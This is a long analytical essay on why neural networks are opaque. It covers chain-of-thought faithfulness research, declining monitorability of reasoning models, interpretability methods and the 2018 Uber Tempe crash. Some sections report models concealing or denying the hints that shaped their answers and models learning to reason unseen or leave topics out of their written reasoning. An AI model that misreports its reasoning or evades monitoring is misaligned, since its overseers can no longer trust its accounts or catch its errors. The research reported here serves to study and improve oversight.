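Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is often all that a customer sees. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young calls this suppression, which may be too strong a word, since the instructions asked the model to select one option and a short exam answer leaves little room to discuss hints. Either way, an investigator who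 has only the final answer would miss most of the disclosures.

### Unfaithful or merely incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse incomplete reasoning with inaccurate reasoning. A transformer spreads its calculation over many units at once, so any short text about it must leave things out. Reasoning that omits a hint might still be accurate about the steps it includes.

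A hint test on three small models classed at least 80 percent of the relevant reasoning as unfaithful. Researchers then replaced all of the reasoning that had failed the test with three dots. If that text had no effect on the answer, the answer should have stayed the same, but it changed more than 20 percent of the time in many settings and 60 percent in one. A statistical analysis also indicated that a hint can act partly through the written steps even when they never mention it.

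Another of their experiments is less persuasive. They had the models answer each question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90 percent in 16 attempts for one model, which they take as a sign that the models often left out the hint for lack of space. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13 percent of its attempts would also reach that figure, since 1 − 0.87^16 is about 0.89. A refused applicant receives only one explanation, which might omit the real cause even if one of 15 others would have mentioned it. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hints were hidden in labels or visual marks.

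The paper's main point still holds. Silence about a hint doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false, and the paper does not claim that all written reasoning is faithful. But the difference between leaving something out and saying something false may matter less to someone deciding whether to trust an explanation than it does to a researcher. If the bank's letter accurately describes how the model weighed income and debt but omits that her postcode changed the outcome, the applicant has still been misled.

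Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. If it answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, at least one of its arguments is wrong, and something other than the rivers' lengths probably determined the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were not perfectly faithful.

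### What a model can report about itself

Some of a model's statements about itself, such as that it doesn't know an answer, do rest on an internal signal. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question and are active by default. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates other features that switch them off. By altering these features directly, the researchers could make the model answer questions it had no information about, or decline ones it could have answered.

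The connection is crude, because the signal seems to depend more on whether a name is familiar than on whether the model has the particular fact. In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name and then invented a paper by that person. Lindsey and colleagues are unsure whether any of this amounts to deeper self-knowledge, and expect that more advanced models may have more sophisticated versions of it.

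Reports about what influenced an answer are much less dependable. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. One would expect the two rates to be closer if the model were simply reporting what had affected its answer. The rates may reflect what people find worth mentioning in the texts it learned from. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings of a worse failure, in which models wrote that they saw no hint in the question while using it to choose their answer.

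### Less of the reasoning appears on the page

A language model's written reasoning is becoming less likely to include even the main steps of a long calculation. Until recently, an observer could expect to find those steps in the text, because models could not solve difficult problems without writing their reasoning down.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that let people follow what a model is doing are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

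In one test, researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any steps. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and other methods give different results. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT time horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour, and 9.2 minutes with a method that probably errs on the low side. The addition of 36 and 59 was a much simpler example, in which the model also produced its answer, 95, without writing any working.

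Models have also become better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at this and treated the finding as reassuring. By December, AISI had found that recent models did it better than earlier ones, although they still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested models with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

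OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes. One is that models are getting better at predicting text. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. For example, a model that gave every correct next token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Models with lower perplexity after their first stage of training could do more reasoning without writing it down, as could models with certain changes to their design. Later stages of training can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI warns that measures of unwritten reasoning and of this control are imperfect stand-ins for how well people can monitor a model, but expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

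Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that the company did not intend this change.

The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats written reasoning as one more learned intermediate step, like the features one developer takes from another's model in transfer learning. Training shapes the text to help produce a good answer, and helping an observer predict the model's behaviour is a separate task. Extra training on this second task substantially restored the usefulness of the reasoning in models where the researchers had deliberately damaged it, and improved safety predictions for undamaged models on three sets of tests. However, developers would have to choose to do this training, and text that predicts behaviour well can still omit the cause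 of a particular decision.

### Reading the model instead of asking it

If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers can try to read its internal activity directly, as they did with the sum. This is called mechanistic interpretability, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts the field's successes and setbacks. Researchers first hoped to find a single unit, or neuron, for each concept, but did not. In 2023 they had early success treating concepts as combinations of neurons, the approach behind the features in the addition study. By 2024 and 2025, different teams were producing different maps of the same model, and a feature that supposedly stood for "God" might also respond to text with no logical connection to religion. When researchers used the maps for practical work such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally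 did as well or better.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that the field had given up on individual neurons too early. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with public weights, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, since the two can have different jobs, and attributes most of the earlier confusion to ordinary problems that researchers can fix.

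Opinions on the importance of this differ widely. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes one OpenAI employee who called it possibly a major moment in scientific history, and another observer who noticed that specialists seemed to find it merely fine. He considers it an important update but does not think it means interpretability will soon be solved, and he cautions that the 90 percent is not directly comparable with the much lower figures quoted before. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is enthusiastic about the prospects but describes the field as very far from a solution.

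A list of what each neuron does would not by itself explain a decision, though it would be a huge advance on the convolutional networks' unnamed mixtures. Pomerleau could name most of ALVINN's hidden units and still had to work out how they combined. Explaining 36 + 59 also required knowing which features acted on that sum and how their results combined. Small gaps in the list would add up, too. If one neuron in ten were unreadable, and these were scattered at random, a chain of ten neurons would be fully readable only about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). Real calculations run along many chains at once, so some gaps may not matter, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

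Specialists with access to a model's weights can sometimes use these tools to establish why it gave a particular answer, if they choose a suitable case and have a good idea what to look for. Inference-opacity is therefore somewhat less complete than it was for the researchers who tried to find out how networks recognised race, but a bank can't yet use the tools to explain each of its refusals.

### What a court or regulator could rely on

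Suppose the bank replaces its toy network with a language model. The model reads the application and recommends refusal, writing that debts of 20,000 are too high for an income of 30,000. As with the toy network, an ombudsman can check the figures and ask the bank to defend this reason. If the bank adopts the reason as its own, the ombudsman can also hold the bank to it when the next applicant has the same income and debts. The ombudsman can do this whether or not the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its recommendation, because the bank is defending only the reason.

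The ombudsman could not safely conclude that nothing else affected the recommendation. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 refusals, 50 happened only because of the applicant's postcode, and the model never mentions the postcode in the other 950. At the 39 percent rate that Chen and colleagues found for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning would disclose about 20 of the 50. The remaining 30 would make up about 3 percent of the roughly 980 files that don't mention the postcode. Finding no mention of it in a file would therefore reduce the chance that the refusal was improper from 5 percent to about 3. At the 89.9 percent rate of the best model in Young's tests, the chance would fall to about 0.5 percent. But these rates come from exam questions with planted hints, and nobody knows the right figure for loans.

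An explicit mention of the postcode would deserve far more weight than its omission and would justify a closer look. It wouldn't be conclusive, though, because a model can mention something that made no difference to its answer.

Changing the suspected cause, as the researchers did, is more reliable. The ombudsman could have the bank run the application 100 times with the applicant's real postcode and 100 times with another, changing nothing else. If the model recommended refusal 70 times with the real postcode and 40 times with the other, the postcode affects its recommendations, whatever reasons it wrote. This test shows how the model tends to treat such an application. It can't prove that the postcode decided the run that led to her refusal, because that run might also have ended in refusal with the other postcode.

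Such a test requires the same version of the model, with the same settings and hidden instructions, and the supplier may since have replaced that version. A regulator would need to make lenders record these details from the start, along with the model's full reasoning and final answer. If the bank waits until the hearing to ask the model why it refused the applicant, the reply will be newly written text, possibly from a version that had no part in the decision.

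## Whether variety of design or sheer size makes networks opaque

The networks described so far differ in design, and researchers have used different methods to examine them. Networks might be opaque because there are so many kinds to learn about, or because they are too big to follow, whatever their design. Settling on one design should help if variety is the main cause, but if the cause is size, people need smaller models or shorter descriptions of large ones.

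### Five suspected causes

Søgaard argues for size as the cause of inference-opacity. He examines five properties of deep networks that other writers have blamed:

- **Size:** the network has a huge number of parameters.
- **Continuity:** it calculates with quantities such as 0.37 instead of yes-or-no categories.
- **Nonlinearity:** its output does not change in proportion to its input.
- **Instrumentality:** its hidden units have no defined meaning.
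- **Incrementality:** training adjusts the parameters a batch at a time, so the order of the data matters.

Søgaard starts with a model that people already find transparent, adds one property, and asks whether the model has become opaque. He points out that the reverse test, removing one property from a network to see whether it becomes clear, fails if opacity has two causes. If a book is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences won't make it easy. His two starting points are a small decision tree and Naive Bayes, which can classify a film review by giving each word a weight, based on how often it appears in positive and negative reviews, and combining the weights.

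If a short review has four positive words and two negative ones, a person can see why Naive Bayes classifies it as positive. Nobody can take in thousands of words with different weights, or a decision tree with a million nested questions, so size is enough to cause inference-opacity. But anyone can still recalculate a single Naive Bayes weight by counting words in the training reviews, no matter how many other weights there are, so size alone does not cause training-opacity.

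Small Naive Bayes models are continuous and small decision trees are nonlinear, but both are transparent, so neither continuity nor nonlinearity makes a model opaque by itself. Instrumentality doesn't make a small model opaque either. For example, mass is volume times density, but a decision tree that splits on mass is no harder to follow than one that splits on volume.

Incrementality causes training-opacity, even in a network with two parameters, unless the method is guaranteed to reach the same result in any order. It has no effect on inference-opacity, because a random starting network could, by a very unlikely coincidence, have exactly the same weights as a trained one, and the two would be equally hard to interpret.

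One simple nonlinear function may be easy to understand, but a network chains many of them together. Søgaard responds with a chain of two:

- If x is above 30, f = 3x + 4. Otherwise f = x.
- If f is above 15, g = 4f + 3. Otherwise g = x.

| x | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 4 × 20 + 3 = 83 |
| 40 | 3 × 40 + 4 = 124 | 4 × 124 + 3 = 499 |

The chain is equivalent to three rules, returning x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. That is about as complicated as a small decision tree. Søgaard accepts that a long enough chain would be opaque, but he counts length as a form of size. He found no small inference-opaque model in the literature, so he hypothesizes that none exist.

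### A rule with one parameter

The test that follows is a new one and does not come from Søgaard. It uses the logistic map, a formula that mathematicians often use to introduce chaos:

new x = 4x(1 − x)

Suppose a lender turns each application into a number between 0 and 1, applies this formula ten times, and lends if the result is above 0.5. The formula's only parameter is the 4. Two applicants start at 0.200 and 0.201.

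| Repetitions | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.642 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.546 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| 9 | 0.962 | 0.449 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.989 |

The lender refuses the first applicant and accepts the second. Between 0 and 1 the decision flips 1,024 times, so a decision tree would need 1,024 cut-offs to reproduce it. By Søgaard's own test, a tree of that size would be opaque.

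It is less clear whether the formula itself is opaque. Anyone with a calculator can trace an application in ten lines, which nobody can do for the pneumonia network. But the ten lines give no reason like "her debts are too high", and they don't show the first applicant what kind of change would help. When the parameter is 4, an expert can give a general account. Writing x as sin²(θ) turns each repetition into a doubling of the angle θ, so the decision depends on where the angle ends up after ten doublings. When the parameter is 3.9, no such formula is known, and the expert can do little more than run the calculation.

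The hypothesis therefore looks doubtful if "small" means having few parameters, and much safer if it means doing little calculation. Søgaard could fairly reply that ten repetitions make a long chain of calculation. In an ordinary layered network, a long chain also requires many parameters, because each layer has its own. But a recurrent network reuses the same parameters at every step, so its chain can grow without new ones. Søgaard notes that one design may need a million parameters to express what another expresses in a thousand, although he still attributes the opacity to size.

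Small trained networks make a fairer test than the logistic map, which no sensible lender would use. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of such networks, including recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers used the weights of a 10-parameter network for lists of two numbers to calculate that it would fail on about one list in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They believe they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters.

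The researchers did not fully understand a network with 432 parameters, which processes lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. Five of its 16 hidden units track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out a recent entry. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that the researchers could not work out.

ARC sets a much stricter standard than Søgaard does. Its researchers want an explanation that predicts the network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as testing it on random lists. An expert might meet Søgaard's definition with less. Pomerleau mostly explained a network of about 4,000 weights by a looser standard than ARC's, but the regular geometry of roads helped him. A network's parameter count is therefore only a rough guide to its opacity. *TinyStories* (2023) offers preliminary evidence that smaller language models are easier to interpret.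 One of its models had a single layer, though, and that short chain of calculation may have helped as much as the model's small size.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the length of the chain directly by counting the longest run of steps a model can perform between points a person can read, such as the words of its written reasoning. For Google's Gemma 3 transformer models, the count is at most 4,490 with one billion parameters and at most 11,662 with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps to the smaller model's limit. In a recurrent network, the chain grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

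A calculation can be opaque even when it takes few steps. A computer can add a million numbers in about 20 rounds by adding pairs in parallel, but nobody could take in all million numbers. A network can therefore be opaque because it involves too many numbers or because its chain of steps is too long, and its design has a large effect on the length of the chain.

Some philosophers reject the link between size and opacity. In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) respond to an objection from Prasetya and defend the view that adding complexity to an explanation does not make a phenomenon less explainable. This may be compatible with Søgaard's position, since an explanation can exist without anybody being able to follow it, although an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs one that somebody can follow.

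Training can be as sensitive to small changes as the logistic map. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, compare it to placing a ball on the ridge of a roof, where a tiny difference in position can lead to a very different outcome. Søgaard thinks that a complete training history would in principle make training accessible, though summarising one would be very hard. Stein and Raidl reply that even designers with full access may not understand how a network learned, and that some of this opacity may be irreducible. An engineer could use a full record to replay the training, but might learn as little from it as from the ten-line trace of the loan decision.

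### What changes with the design

One argument that variety makes networks opaque is that many explanation methods work on only one kind of network. A class activation map needs the grids of a convolutional network, and colouring a text by the value of a memory cell needs a network with memory cells. An engineer with years of experience in one design may be a beginner with the next. If machine opacity is diverse and unstable, as some philosophers hold, a hospital that replaces its recurrent network with a transformer may have to work out afresh how to explain its decisions.

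Interpretability methods have carried over fairly well between some designs. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three interpretability methods developed for transformers on newer recurrent models, including Mamba. The first, steering, takes the difference between a model's internal activity when it shows a behaviour and when it doesn't, then adds that difference to the model's activity to push it towards the behaviour. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by up to 0.15 in a Mamba model and up to 0.2 in a similar transformer.

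Researchers fine-tuned models to answer questions wrongly when the text mentioned "Bob" and correctly when it mentioned "Alice". They then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity as they processed the Alice texts. When applied to the activity from the Bob texts, the classifier could often recover the right answer even though the model's output was wrong. The method worked in a recurrent model, as it had in transformers.

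The third method extracts provisional predictions from the middle layers. It worked on both designs because both have layers that add their results to a running total, so its success is little evidence that it would work on older recurrent networks without that feature.

Different designs may also learn similar solutions. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) concerns recurrent networks that add numbers which wrap around, like the hours on a clock. Earlier work found that a small transformer did this by representing the numbers as waves, and the recurrent networks show wave-like structure too.

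Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the difference between a recurrent network and a transformer is unlikely to affect how a public servant can interpret the output. They instead classify systems by whether experts can inspect the system's logic, and by whether the organisation trained it for the task or adapted a general model from a supplier.

### One model or many glued together

If variety were the main cause of opacity, the spread of transformers should have reduced it. By 2022 transformers led the rankings in language, image recognition and speech recognition, fields where researchers had once used quite different networks. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) ask whether this unification brings the same benefits as unification in science, where the kinetic theory of gases, for example, explains several laws that physicists had treated as separate. They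 accept that researchers can now read each other's papers and borrow techniques more easily, but doubt that sharing a design has made the models easier to explain, because researchers still struggle to say how that design works.

At one extreme described in a 2021 Stanford report, a general-purpose model is in effect one model, which uses the same few mechanisms for many tasks. Suppose a hospital uses a transformer both to predict kidney injury and to compare scans. A single mechanism for comparing quantities might detect both that creatinine has risen since yesterday and that a tumour has grown since the last scan. Researchers who understood that mechanism would understand part of how the model performs both tasks.

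At the other extreme, the model is effectively many separate models. It uses different mechanisms for kidneys and scans, so explaining its kidney alerts doesn't help explain how it reads scans. If a model performs ten tasks with five mechanisms each, researchers may have as few as five mechanisms to study, if the tasks share them all, or as many as fifty, if they share none.

Fishman and Hancox-Li considered it unclear where real models fell between these extremes. A later finding by Lindsey and colleagues gives some support to sharing, though it concerns only one feature in one model. The feature that helped Claude 3.5 Haiku add 6 and 9 also helped it predict the year of a journal volume.

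Fishman and Hancox-Li also warn that unification may make models more opaque, at least at first. Engineers used to prepare inputs that people understood, such as the ratio of debt to income. A general-purpose network takes in rawer data and forms its own features, so the readable stage disappears. Models that handle both text and images also combine them in ways nobody fully understands. Better explanation methods might make up for this, and researchers have since made progress. For example, they have found that many individual neurons may be understandable.

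The dominance of transformers may also be partly accidental. Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that convolutional networks became competitive on large image collections once engineers added some of the improvements developed for transformers. Regulations designed around transformers could therefore become outdated.

Researchers have concentrated on one main design for years and still cannot generally say why a large model gives a particular output, which is fairly strong evidence that variety of design is not the main cause of opacity. Design still affects which methods work and how long the hidden calculation can be, but size remains an obstacle even within a single design.

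### Shorter summaries and readable models

If a network is too big to understand, one remedy is to summarise it with a smaller model. Søgaard notes that researchers can sometimes remove 19 out of 20 parameters with only a small loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000. A summary that people can read must leave out far more, and it becomes less faithful as it gets shorter, much as a half-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* omits more than a full page. He expresses the choice as a quantity to minimise, which in simplified form is:

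disagreements with the network + λ × size of the summary

Suppose a bank summarises its network's decisions on 1,000 applications as a set of rules, and scores each summary by adding the number of decisions it gets wrong to λ times the number of rules, with lower totals being better. A five-rule summary gets 80 decisions wrong, and a fifty-rule summary gets 20 wrong. If λ is 1, the totals are 85 and 70, so the longer summary is better. If λ is 2, they are 90 and 120, so the shorter one is better. Somebody has to choose λ, and the choice affects how many applicants get a misleading explanation. Even where a summary matches the network's decision, the network may have relied on other factors.

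Some calculations have no useful summary of this kind. A summary that used only a few cut-offs to describe the ten-step loan formula would be right about half the time, although the formula fits on one line.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs in language models, because these allow longer reasoning that never appears in the text. Avoiding them would limit this hidden reasoning without making the network smaller.

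In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain black boxes and use models that people can interpret from the start. A separate explanation that matched the network perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation will be wrong in some cases. Rudin also disputes the common assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate. She finds it especially doubtful when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or payment history.

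Some public bodies already use such models. Rystrøm and colleagues cite a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, which gives each factor a weight, so auditors can see which factors raise the score.

How much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model depends on the data. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that opaque models do better on complex or unstructured data, such as images. This is plausible for X-rays, where the inputs are pixels and a short rule about the brightness of a few pixels would mean little to a doctor. The results are closer for hospital records. When DeepMind predicted kidney injury, its recurrent network ranked about 8 in 100 pairs of patients wrongly and its boosted trees about 11. On intensive-care records, trees have done better.

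But boosted trees aren't readable either, so these comparisons don't show what would be lost by using an interpretable model. Experts also disagree about which models are interpretable. Søgaard notes that people often call random forests, which combine many trees, inherently transparent, while Rystrøm and colleagues classify them as black boxes. They add that a regression with thousands of variables can be too large for a person to grasp, which fits Søgaard's diagnosis.

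A simple model may also make more errors for some people than for others. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that when a model can't be very complex, the easiest way to make it accurate overall is often to fit the majority and neglect minorities and unusual cases. Suppose a lender's readable model is right for 95 percent of 900 typical applicants but only 60 percent of 100 unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 91.5 percent, which looks respectable. The lender could give the exact reason for every decision, including the 40 wrong ones among the unusual applicants.

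## The fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first person killed by an autonomous test vehicle. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system and was testing on public roads. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

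The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash largely from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the timing of the system's decisions to within fractions of a second. Driving systems of this kind learn to recognise objects from examples, but engineers write many of the rules for what the car then does, and the investigators could read those rules.

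### The last 5.6 seconds

The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software combined their readings, labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted where it would go. It based the prediction on the object's earlier positions and on its label, since a vehicle in a traffic lane usually follows the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions.

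Suppose a woman walking towards the car's path was 6.5 metres from it a second ago and is 5 metres from it now. A program can calculate from these two positions that she is moving at 1.5 metres per second and will reach the path in a little over three seconds. If it ignores the first position, it can't calculate her speed and may treat her as a stationary object.

The software changed Herzberg's label again and again.

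| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
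| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its way |

When a label lasted long enough for the software to build a new history of her movement, it treated her as travelling along the road like the rest of the traffic. It never predicted that she would cross. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room.

The car still didn't brake hard. Uber's engineers worried that the unfinished system would detect hazards that weren't there and brake violently, so they had limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a crash required more than this, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It didn't alert the operator when this delay began. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the crash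 after the delay, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gently, without braking hard to soften the impact.

The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the one-second delay alone might not have achieved much. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking at once, within Uber's limits, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 33 mph. After the crash, Uber let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced it to about 23 mph. The wrong predictions in the preceding four seconds affected the outcome far more.

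The Volvo also came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. It did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

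### What the logs could not explain

The investigators found that two design choices kept the software from predicting Herzberg's path. It dropped an object's history when the object's label changed, and it never assigned a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber changed both, along with the braking rules, and ran a later version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran the test itself, and because the new version also contained other changes, the result can't show which change mattered most.

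Nobody explained why the software had classified her as a vehicle, then a bicycle, and never a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk. But its description of the design indicates that the software could label people as pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and could predict that they would cross if it kept that label for long enough. The crosswalk rule therefore explains the wrong predicted path better than the wrong label. Elsewhere the board says only that identifying objects is hard for any such system. The report describes no experiment on the classifier, such as removing the bicycle from the sensor data to see whether the label changed.

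Investigators could therefore trace the crash as far as the learned classifier, but they could not explain why it assigned the labels it did. This hardly weakened the case against Uber, because a company testing an unfinished classifier has to expect wrong labels. The National Transportation Safety Board could still ask what Uber had done to keep a wrong label from killing someone.

The evidence about what Vasquez was looking at was also incomplete. An inward-facing camera showed that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before the crash and lasted about five seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators record unusual events, but the tablet's log showed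 no such activity. Streaming records showed that a television show had been playing on her personal phone throughout the trip, and the board concluded that she was looking at the phone.

However, the phone was outside the camera's view, and her lawyers later gave a different account. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that they said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee. The logs are much better evidence of where she was looking than of what she was looking at, and only the lawyers' account makes her distraction partly work-related.

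### Who had to answer

The NTSB received by far the fullest account. Uber gave it the driving data, the video and a playback of what the sensors had detected. The chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit also served in the group that examined the automation, which gave investigators access to people who knew the design but made the company a participant in an inquiry into its own conduct.

The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to guard against their inattention. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Supervisors rarely checked the inward-facing cameras, even though the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban in under a year. The board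 also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

The board can publish its findings but can't punish anyone. By law it doesn't assign blame, and nobody may use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the crash. It could only recommend that Uber finish building a safety management system. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the board closed this recommendation in April 2024, by which time another developer had bought Uber's self-driving unit. In Bovens's terms, the board was a forum that could question and judge, but the consequences it could impose were mostly bad publicity. That publicity may have helped persuade Uber to put a second person back in each car and begin monitoring operators' attention in real time.

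Arizona's governor acted much sooner, suspending Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash, before anyone had established the cause. Before the crash, the state hadn't required companies that kept an operator in the car to submit a safety plan or even an application. Other companies could still test on those terms when the board reported in November 2019. BTW Media reports that Arizona law later added notification and certification requirements, but that these still rely heavily on companies' own statements.

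Criminal prosecution could have had much heavier consequences. Prosecutors in the county where Herzberg died had worked with Uber before, so the county passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She wrote that her office had reviewed all the evidence it received but, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out, she gave no reasons for her decision. The decision came eight months before the board published its findings on Uber's safety culture. Polk may have had sound legal grounds, since proving a crime requires more than showing that a company was careless, but the public can't assess them without knowing her reasons.

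Her letter did recommend an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed these arguments against the evidence.

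*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona law journal, notes that Uber had also settled quickly with Herzberg's family. A civil trial might have forced the company to defend its decisions in public. The body with the best account of Uber's conduct had no power to punish it, and the operator was the only person a court sentenced.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human closest to a failed automated system absorbs the blame, despite having had only limited control, and this protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447. A moral crumple zone is almost the reverse of a responsibility gap,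 since people find someone to blame but perhaps blame that person too much.

The distribution of punishment in Tempe fits the idea well. Vasquez had not designed the braking rules, switched off Volvo's safety systems or removed her colleague from the car, yet she was the only person convicted. Visual Expert, a site on human perception in accidents, points out that the board's list of contributing factors omits the faults of the driving system. But the board does criticise the system's design in its detailed findings, so it hardly protected the technology from blame.

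Elish's condition of limited control fits Vasquez's conviction less well, because she doesn't seem to have been powerless. She had a working steering wheel and brake pedal, and the board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react usefully, but her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alarm. She had also completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and knew that Uber banned phones.

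Research on how people defer to machines complicates this judgment. Psychologists distinguish between following a machine's bad advice, as a loan officer might by approving a mistaken refusal, and missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In the second case, people monitoring an automated system often stop checking it properly, which researchers call automation complacency. In an experiment published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers do two tasks by hand while a computer checked for engine faults. They missed many more of the computer's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. Volunteers did well when monitoring the computer was their only task.

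The NTSB reviewed this research and concluded that people become worse at noticing a system's failures as the system becomes more reliable. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. When the company removed the second operator, the remaining one also had to record events on a tablet, although Vasquez wasn't doing that when the car hit Herzberg.

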